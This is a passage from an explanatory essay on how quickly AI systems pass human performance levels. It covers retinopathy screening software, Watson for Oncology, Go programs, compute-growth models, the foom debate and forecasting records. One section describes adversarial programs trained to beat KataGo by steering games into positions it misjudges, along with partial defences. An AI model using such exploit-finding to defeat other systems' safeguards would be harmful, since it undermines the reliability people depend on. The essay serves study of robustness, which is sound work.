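The same programs generally did better in Atlanta than in Seattle, and the quality of the photographs probably mattered much more than the amount of disease. Atlanta's staff routinely widened patients' pupils with eye drops and retook bad photographs, and only 2.5% of visits there produced ungradable images, compared with 16.2% in Seattle. Lee and colleagues also cited a difference in disease, with rates of 15% in Atlanta and 30% in Seattle, but these rates include the ungradable visits. Excluding those visits, the original grades show retinopathy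 in about 12% of visits in Atlanta and 14% in Seattle.

### Screening in England

In England, up to three people grade each patient's photographs, and researchers have mainly asked whether software could do the first check. Heydon, Egan and colleagues tested version 2.1 of the EyeArt software on 30,405 screening visits in *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (2021). It flagged all 462 patients with either of the two more severe grades of retinopathy. Its overall sensitivity was 95.7%, but its specificity was only 54.0%.

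*The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* reported that an earlier version had 91.3% sensitivity and 91.1% specificity on more than 100,000 visits. The two studies used different patients and software versions, so the fall in specificity has no single explanation. Part of it comes from the English programme counting patients with retinopathy too mild to refer as false alarms. They made up 47% of the 12,984 patients whom EyeArt flagged unnecessarily.

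Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. They ran eight systems on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in North East London, 201,438 of which had complete grades. No company had trained its system on these images or could see the human grades.

| System | Referable cases flagged | Proliferative cases flagged | Patients without retinopathy flagged |
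|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% |

All eight systems found nearly all cases of the most dangerous disease, unlike the worst program in the American study. They differed far more in how many healthy patients they flagged. Using one as a first filter would spare human graders between 26% and 77% of the visits, depending on the system. MONA would save the most work but missed about one referable case in six.

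Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that the systems did at least as well as the first human grader on the two more severe grades. The graders marked 95.8% of proliferative cases for referral, and every system flagged at least that share. But the comparison is uneven, because a system's flag could mean any retinopathy or a photograph it could not read. The graders noticed at least some retinopathy in 98.4% of proliferative cases and 99.4% of cases one grade below. Only NEC and EyeArt flagged a larger share of both.

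A different bias favours the graders, because colleagues rechecked only a tenth of the patients whom the first grader had judged free of retinopathy, so some of the graders' mistakes were not counted. Given that there were errors in both directions, the best systems were probably about as good as the first grader at noticing severe disease, and perhaps better.

The systems performed less well across the full range of patients. The English programme expects its graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease, and only Remidio met both standards, at 87.0% and 80.9%. This test is harsh on software designed to flag mild disease, but the results rule out calling these systems generally superhuman at the work human graders do.

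### Differences between groups of patients

For severe disease, each London system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups, between men and women, and between richer and poorer areas. The differences were larger for milder referable disease. DRISTi, for example, flagged 91.0% of referable cases among White patients and 83.9% among Black patients.

Age made the most difference. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease was 90.2% in patients under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. Among patients who did not need a referral, DRISTi wrongly flagged 25% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those in the oldest group. Cataracts and small pupils make older people's retinas harder to photograph, which affects human graders as well as programs. In a separate check at two London centres, the human graders who read the images first recognised 99.4% of active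 proliferative cases as referable in patients under 30 and 91.7% in patients aged 75 or over.

Both head-to-head studies may overstate the products' performance, because companies could decline to take part. Five of 23 companies accepted in the United States and eight of 25 in London.

### Google's system in Thailand and India

Google did not take part in either comparison, so those results cannot show whether its system kept its 2016 lead. Studies from Asia give better evidence. In Thailand's national programme, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease, according to *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*. Retinal Physician describes this as matching retina specialists, but adds that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality. Poor lighting and unreliable internet also disrupted the work.

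Clinics in India have used the system for more than 600,000 patients. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or worse retinopathy in a random sample of 4,537 patients. The system graded the cases it missed as moderate, so it still detected disease in those patients. The team included Google employees, but the study is good evidence that a carefully monitored system can perform well long after its first test.

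One product's success is weak evidence that another will work. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several products in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%. Most of the research measures accuracy rather than whether patients keep their sight, as *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes.

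### Watson in medicine

Retinopathy programs had a clear question and thousands of graded photographs. After the 2011 quiz match, IBM tried to use Watson for a much less clearly defined job, advising doctors on cancer treatment. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train the main product of this effort, Watson for Oncology. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid.

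The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a separate adviser. A University of Texas audit found that the hospital had spent more than $62 million on the project, which was never used to treat patients. The auditors examined contracts and spending but not the quality of the advice, so their report is evidence that the project failed, but not that the advice was bad.

Published studies of Watson for Oncology mostly measured concordance, the share of cases in which the doctors' choice was among the treatments that the program recommended or considered acceptable. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) reported 93% concordance for 638 patients at an Indian hospital. But the doctors had reconsidered only the cases where they disagreed with the program. They did this without seeing its advice, but the review could still raise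 the figure and not lower it.

Agreement also depended heavily on the cancer and the country. *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China* (Zhou et al., 2019) found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer, which Chinese doctors often treated with different drugs than American doctors did. The level of agreement does not prove the program right or wrong, and a program that always agreed with the doctors could never be better than they were.

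In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatment recommendations by the company's Watson supercomputer. The developers had trained the program on small numbers of invented cases instead of real patients' records, according to the article (*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*). IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

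IBM's researchers had three advantages with *Jeopardy!* that they lacked with cancer treatment. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one accepted answer, whereas several treatments may be reasonable for the same patient. The researchers also had many thousands of old clues with known answers, but few records of closely similar patients. Finally, they could score a new version of Watson on the quiz within hours, while the result of a cancer treatment may take years to appear, and nobody finds out what another treatment would have done for that patient.

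Watson's lead over human players on the quiz show Jeopardy! came partly from fast buzzing and better betting, which are useless in a hospital, and no study had shown that it was better than doctors at choosing treatments. Its failure in medicine therefore doesn't show that a superhuman skill disappeared when conditions changed.

### How superhuman Go programs lost

KataGo is a free Go program that learns mainly from self-play, like AlphaGo Zero, and is far stronger than any human professional in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes another program trained solely to beat it. With no change to the rules, that program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

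Human amateurs could easily beat the winner, which had beaten KataGo by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to do the same without a computer's help during play. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games. The method also worked against other leading Go programs.

These results violate an assumption behind Elo ratings, that a single number can describe each player's strength. By the Elo formula, the attacking program's 97% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 points, which would put it far above KataGo and therefore above every human professional. Yet amateurs, who lose to KataGo, beat the attacking program.

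Defences have helped only partly. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three: training KataGo on positions from the known attack, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the earlier attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three systems in most games. Most of the reliable new attacks exploited variations of the same weakness, which suggests that the programs had learned to answer particular examples without learning the general idea.

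### Average and worst-case strength

A rating measures average strength against the opponents a player usually meets. If a share pᵢ of the games is against opponents of type i, and the program wins a share wᵢ of those games, then

average strength = Σ pᵢwᵢ

worst-case strength = the smallest wᵢ

Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against one unusual type, which it meets once in 10,000 games. Its average win rate is 99.89%, so the weakness barely affects its rating, even though its worst-case win rate is 3%. If half its opponents learn to play the unusual way, the same unchanged program's average falls to about 51%.

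Defenders of the programs can argue that a narrow weakness does not undo a large average lead. KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, and people have blind spots too. An attacker can play millions of practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo, but no human champion would agree to play that many. This argument is convincing on the question of when programs became better than people at ordinary Go, so the dates based on matches and ratings can stand.

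Superhuman performance is much less convincing when somebody can choose the conditions. A human professional who lost to the same trick several times would probably work out what was happening, but a fixed program can keep losing the same way until its developers retrain it. Being superhuman on average is then poor protection, because an opponent who knows the weakness will play to exploit it.

An average can also hide serious failures that nobody is trying to cause. In the American retinopathy study, one of the seven programs had the highest specificity on the regraded images but missed a quarter of the patients with proliferative disease. It was better than the hospitals' own graders at recognising healthy patients, who are the large majority, but much worse at finding the few most likely to go blind.

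## Why the human range is crossed quickly or slowly

Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, while image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to the level of a trained person. Writers on AI disagree about why. Some argue that people differ so little from one another that a system that matches the weakest should soon pass the best. Others point to how much computing power, money and staff a task attracts, or to how easily a system can check its own answers. The answer affects how far these histories apply to an AI system that could do most kinds of mental work.

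### How much people differ

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known argument for a narrow human range. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein near the left end. He puts the two people very close together because their brains have the same parts and differ only in small genetic details, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar chart in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

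Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains what a narrow human range would mean for forecasts. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

Measured performance varies far more than the chart suggests. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the contestants scored zero and one scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have almost the same design.

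*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) explains why the human range could be hard to cross even though human brains are similar. It compares people to a yard of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing a tank may take an afternoon, but an engineer whose home-made car has just matched the slowest rocket car could need two more centuries to match the fastest. Similarly, harmful mutations could make some people much worse at a task than others, even if designing a better mind is very hard.

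Grace's argument removes the main reason to think the human range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. AI Impacts accepts this and concludes that differences between people are weak evidence for either fast or slow AI progress.

The histories of particular tasks are better evidence, but they are mixed. Chess programs started near beginner level and spent decades within the human range. Image classifiers and text summarisers took much longer to reach beginner level than to go from there to the level of a trained or average person.

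Slate Star Codex offers an explanation that fits these cases fairly well. The human brain evolved for tasks such as seeing and moving, so people may be able to use only a little of its power for chess. Beginners therefore play so badly that even a crude program can match them, while a few people learn to use much more of that power. Nearly everyone sees well, so a program has to be good before it can match anybody at recognising objects, and the best people are not far ahead of the rest.

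One problem with this explanation is that the ImageNet range was narrow partly because nobody had practised the task for more than about a day. Slate Star Codex also gives driving as a counterexample. Driving relies on sight and movement, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. The blog suggests that the cars were superhuman at some parts of driving, such as reacting quickly, and much worse than people at others, such as dealing with ice.

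A single line from mouse to Einstein cannot represent such a mixture. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the assumption that intelligence has a linear order. The chart is therefore a poor guide to individual tasks, and the human range is narrow for some of them at most.

AI Impacts may also have overestimated how long AI took to cross some ranges. It guessed that AI would need at least a decade to go from beginner to champion at *Jeopardy!* IBM's team needed only about four years, possibly starting close to beginner level. But the team had already worked on question answering for six years, so the guess could still be right for the field as a whole.

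### Growth in computing power, algorithms and staff

AI systems cross a wide human range in less time if the resources behind them grow quickly. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs' computing power grew by an average of 38% a year, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. In Go, the corresponding gain was 246 points.

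Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings, but that figure includes some of the effect of better software, because software improved over the same years and the calculation included only computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. In 1997, Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level.

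Resources for a task can increase abruptly when a large company takes it up, as happened with Go. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, it used roughly 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov, and each was about 100 times as powerful, which gave AlphaGo about 7,500 times the computing power.

Hardware still cannot explain AlphaGo's later progress. If each tenfold increase in computing power added 246 points, its gain of 1,714 points in 15 months would have required about ten million times as much computing power. By then DeepMind was using less hardware during play, and training could not plausibly have grown enough to make up the difference, so better methods must account for most of the gain.

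Researchers combine the two kinds of progress in a measure called effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the computation, every training run with that method has three times the effective compute of an equally large run with the old one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as its main input because this measure tracks progress better than raw computation.

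Both parts are growing fast for today's largest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training computation is growing about fivefold a year and that algorithms are improving roughly two- to sixfold a year. Staff numbers have risen too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites headcount growth of roughly 140% a year at AI laboratories since ChatGPT appeared, but only about 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector.

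Increased investment in a task is partly a result of progress as well as a cause of it. AlexNet's success led the other leading ImageNet teams to adopt convolutional networks within two years, and companies are more willing to pay for a large project once a small one has worked. So a surge of money into a task doesn't prove that the money caused AI to cross the human range.

### A simple model of crossing time

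Suppose W is the number of powers of ten of effective compute between a system at beginner level and one above the best human. If training computation grows by a factor c each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, then

crossing time in years = W / (log10 c + log10 a)

A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, applied a similar idea to the whole economy. It estimated the increase in effective compute developers would need to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and used this to study how long the change would take.

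The table uses an invented width of six powers of ten, or a factor of one million.

| Growth in computation a year | Gain from algorithms a year | Powers of ten a year | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (doubling every 18 months) | none | 0.20 | 30 years |
| 5 times | 1.1 times | 0.74 | 8 years |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 0.88 | 7 years |
| 5 times | 2 times | 1.00 | 6 years |
| 5 times | 3 times | 1.18 | 5 years |
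| 5 times | 6 times | 1.48 | 4 years |

With threefold to sixfold gains from algorithms, AI systems take four or five years to cross the same range that would once have taken them a generation, even if the task and the people stay the same.

The growth rates are uncertain, particularly for algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the analysis behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability. Comparing individual models with earlier ones that they matched using less computation gave yearly reductions of anywhere from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten. The researchers considered this second method quite unreliable.

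Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. For ImageNet, the halving time was nine months, or about 2.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months (a yearly gain of eight to 1.4 times).

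The growth rate of computation also depends on what one counts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, half the rate for the largest training runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute grows by a factor of ten a year. At that rate, crossing the human range in the example would take six years.

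### Trying the model on chess and ImageNet

Chess is one of the few tasks with enough data to estimate the width of the human range. The range spans 2,102 Elo points, and programs gained 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, so it is 8.7 powers of ten wide. The width in effective compute is probably larger, because better software contributed to the 242 points. When IBM's Deep Blue team planned its hardware, it expected to gain 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed alone, which gives a width of 10.5 powers of ten.

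Crossing 10.5 powers of ten in 49 years requires gaining 0.21 powers of ten a year. Growth of 38% a year in computing power accounts for 0.14, so better programs would have accounted for the other 0.07, an improvement of about 19% a year. If effective compute had grown 15 to 30 times a year instead, as in the last two rows of the table, the chess crossing would have taken about seven to nine years. This assumes that the Deep Blue team's estimate also holds for much weaker programs.

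The ImageNet range was probably narrower than the chess range. Better algorithms gave a gain of 2.5 times a year. If the computation behind the best image classifiers also grew fivefold a year, three years of progress would equal 3.3 powers of ten. The chess crossing took about 16 times as long as the ImageNet one. On these figures, faster growth accounts for a factor of about five in that difference, and the narrower range for a factor of about three. The split is rough, but it suggests that neither faster growth nor a narrower range can explain the difference alone.

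A sudden increase in resources can also make a long crossing look short. Suppose the width is six powers of ten, and effective compute doubles every 18 months for ten years, covering two of them. A large company then takes up the task and uses 10,000 times as much compute, which covers the other four. The system passes the best human after ten years instead of 30, and someone who started watching in the ninth year sees most of the crossing happen within about a year.

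### Where the model fails

The model assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount of skill. Some board games behave like this. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and found that strength rose smoothly with computation. The smooth rise might be a result of Hex's simple rules, according to the study. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago, two other simple board games, but these games are much easier to simulate than most human work.

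Algorithms also improve very unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that one change in language models, from an older network type called the LSTM to the transformer, accounted for 72% of the measured efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. A short crossing that included such a change would be much faster than the average rate of progress predicts.

The size of that gain depended on how much computation developers used. An earlier estimate of total algorithmic progress over about a decade was 22,000-fold. The new study found that for very small models the progress could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years. Computation and algorithms are therefore not independent, although the formula assumes they are. If developers stopped building larger models, much of the apparent gain from algorithms could disappear.

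The gain of 1.1 times a year in the table's second row reflects an extreme version of this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that only a factor of about 2.6 in the 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale, or roughly 9% a year.

Training computation may not keep growing at recent rates either. If it grew fivefold a year through 2030, developers would have roughly 3,000 times as much as in early 2026. Thompson and colleagues point out that costs rise with computing power when hardware stops getting cheaper, so a range spanning ten orders of magnitude in computation could become too expensive to finish crossing.

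More computation may add little if a system has no way to check which answers are good, as with Watson's advice on cancer treatment.

### Cheap and exact feedback

In Go, a program can play a full game in minutes or less, learn for certain who won and start again. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) lists the properties that make this possible: the rules are known and involve no chance, both players see the whole board, and games take little computation to simulate and are easy to score. The essay argues that Go is hard only because each position offers so many moves.

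AlphaGo Zero played millions of practice games in three days. In surgery or teaching, nobody can run that many trials so quickly, and people may disagree about the result of each one.

Mathematics and programming offer something similar when a computer can check the answer, as it can for *FrontierMath* problems and contest programs. AI systems have improved very quickly at both.

Exact feedback alone does not ensure fast progress. Chess programs could always play each other, and the winner was always clear, but they took decades to surpass people because early computers were slow and nobody had a method like AlphaZero's. GPT-6 Astra solved very few of the open Erdős problems, although a computer could check every step of its proofs. A system learns very little from a checker if it almost never succeeds.

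Image classifiers crossed the human range quickly by learning from pictures labelled by people, so a fast crossing doesn't require self-play. But human labels make it harder to improve beyond the human range and to measure that improvement. When a panel of doctors sets the right answers, as in Google's retinopathy study, a program can do better than one doctor, but it cannot score above the panel, even if it detects something that all of them missed.

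Physical work is harder still, because each trial takes time and equipment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports rapid progress in medical diagnosis and science questions, but lists household robot tasks among those at which people keep their advantage. The contrast fits the feedback explanation, although robots also have less training data and must handle objects that vary from home to home.

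Feedback may therefore help determine whether growing inputs produce any progress. That would explain why Go programs improved so quickly after developers combined a good method with a large computing budget.

### From narrow tasks to general AI

The argument that general AI will pass human level quickly rests on three claims: AI crossed the human range fast in tasks that developers targeted, human level was not a barrier to further progress in them, and general ability resembles those tasks. If all three were true, a general system that matched an ordinary person would probably outperform the best people within a few years.

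AI systems crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet and in programming contests, but fast crossings are far from universal. Chess, draughts and Go each took at least 30 years, even though researchers had chosen them as targets. Systems are still stuck on some other tasks, which therefore have no crossing time yet.

The evidence that human level is not a natural barrier is much better. Chess programs' ratings kept rising at a broadly similar rate after the programs passed the best human players, and AlphaGo continued to improve after beating Lee Sedol. The rules of chess and Go don't depend on how well the best human plays. Human level matters more when a system learns by copying people or when people's judgements set the maximum score.

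The weakest claim is that general ability resembles these tasks. Most jobs combine several skills, and a system may need all of them before it can replace a person. For example, a laboratory job might require analysing data, writing reports and handling equipment. Suppose AI crosses the human range in data analysis from 2015 to 2018 and in report writing from 2020 to 2026, but reaches beginner level with the equipment only in 2028 and surpasses the best people in 2050. If the job requires all three skills, AI crosses the human range for the whole job from 2028 to 2050. If the crossing had taken only two years for the equipment, it would also have taken two years for the whole job.

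The slowest skill determines both dates in this example, so an average of crossing times for separate tasks would be a bad forecast. General-purpose language models make the claim more plausible than it was when every task needed its own program, because one new model can improve at mathematics, programming and puzzles together. But their abilities are still uneven, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on *FrontierMath* and ARC-AGI-3 shows.

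General AI could also cross the human range faster than any narrow system did. A system that could do AI research might speed up its own development, which a chess program cannot do. AI Impacts warns that past crossing times are less informative if progress happens this way.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated since 2008 whether one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, a possibility they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter much more.

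In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took DeepMind's new program as evidence for his view that general AI could improve rapidly. The program was stronger than earlier versions, even though it had a simpler design and didn't use the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no serious challenge to professionals to playing far better than them, without any program improving its own design. Yudkowsky argued that such fast progress without self-improvement made his view easier to believe.

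The main difficulty with extending this result to general AI is that feedback is so easy to get in Go. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but replied that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Go was easy for people, but it doesn't show that a system could learn medicine or politics as quickly, because playing more games against itself would not provide the facts it lacked.

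Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple tools with superhuman performance on narrow jobs, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought broad ability would still require complicated combinations of many tools, and that finding one more good tool was little evidence that a single final tool could give its owner an advantage over everyone else. He had also argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that large single innovations are rare and most value comes from many small ones.

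Language models are a serious problem for Hanson's position. Commenting later on Yudkowsky's article, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat more specialised programs using a simple standard design and a great deal of computation. The same basic approach has since spread to contest mathematics, programming and many other tasks.

Part of Hanson's case still holds. Language models depend on accumulated knowledge in a way that AlphaGo Zero did not, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Some of the best results also come from systems that add special procedures to a model, such as the Nemotron entry at the Informatics Olympiad.

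AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that examples of large single innovations that greatly improved a system could change Hanson's view. The transformer is a strong candidate because it accounts for 72% of measured efficiency gains. But that share applies to language-model training at the scale of 2023. The gains are much smaller at small scale, so the transformer's full value appeared only after years of growth in computation.

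### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that AI could transform the world quickly but expects earlier systems to give clear signs of it. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as much effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

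This view is often called "slow takeoff", but *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that "slow" here means smooth. AI might even reach a given level sooner if progress is smooth, because useful early systems could help people develop later ones.

Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many individual tasks. He thought that once AI's contribution matched that of people, it might take about a year to double, rather than weeks. He attributed the jump in Go mainly to spending. Individual programmers had made up the field until DeepMind put a large team on it, and easy improvements are more likely to remain where few people have looked. He expected companies to be spending enormous sums on general AI before it became transformative, which would leave less room for such a jump.

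He suggested plotting Go ratings against research spending to test this, but admitted that he didn't know in detail what had happened. The large increase in computing power fits his account, but AlphaGo's later gains fit it less well because the project already had a large company behind it by then.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a small change in technology can have an enormous effect. In a nuclear reactor, the number of neutrons changes by some factor each generation. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the number about 22,000-fold, while a factor of 1.001 increases it by about as much. He gave human evolution as another example, since people and chimpanzees have similar brains but only people build spacecraft.

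Christiano replied to the argument from evolution that natural selection did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers deliberately make every version of an AI system as useful as they can. This weakens the comparison with chimpanzees but not the reactor example, because the reactor's builders wanted a chain reaction all along.

The recent record of general-purpose models is closer to what Christiano expected. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, even while scores on single tests jumped. But a steady rise in the index doesn't rule out a sudden change in what AI can do. Similarly, the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor can rise smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001, yet the chain reaction starts to grow once the factor passes 1.

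## Forecasts compared with what happened

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Events with an 8% chance sometimes happen, so it takes many dated forecasts to tell whether people usually expect AI to pass human levels too early or too late.

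### Chess, radiology and driverless cars

Some of the best-known forecasts were much too optimistic. In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 40 years after the speech.

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous website that grades well-known predictions, counts the prediction as missed. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton said he had meant only reading images, and that he had been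 wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Promises about driverless cars were also too optimistic. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. It has since expanded to other cities, but only within approved areas. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none by the end of 2020.

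### Go and the MATH benchmark

Go programs improved faster than forecasters expected. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that a computer might beat a top professional without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he said he disliked making predictions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, also suggested about a decade if programs kept improving by one dan a year. Less than two years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

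Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a more systematic set of forecasts in August 2021. Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score that AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

| Date | Median forecast for MATH | Best score |
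|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last score comes from a separate forecasting question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which closed in January 2025.

The first forecast, for 2022, was a best score of 12.7%. Google published its model Minerva on the day the 2022 forecasts came due, raising the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. A day earlier, the forecast would have been too high instead of too low. By 2023, the forecasts were far too low regardless of the exact day used for comparison.

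Progress on the other three benchmarks was less surprising. In 2022 models scored 67.5% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against a forecast of 57.1%. They scored 75.3% at recognising actions in videos, against a forecast of 73.0%. They scored 66.6% on images altered to fool the classifier, below the forecast of 70.4%.

Forecasts improved after this first surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again put too little probability on a high MMLU score.

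### Olympiad gold and hard programming problems

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened:

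| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold level in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large error than four separate ones. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen.

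The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. General pessimism about technology therefore does not fully explain their low AI forecasts.

A more recent forecast underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute counts this result towards the forecast, so GPT-5.2 reached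 the panel's median for 2030 about five years early.

According to a comment below the article, that problem set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous four leading models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With 15 problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.2 probably did better than the panel expected, but how much better is uncertain.

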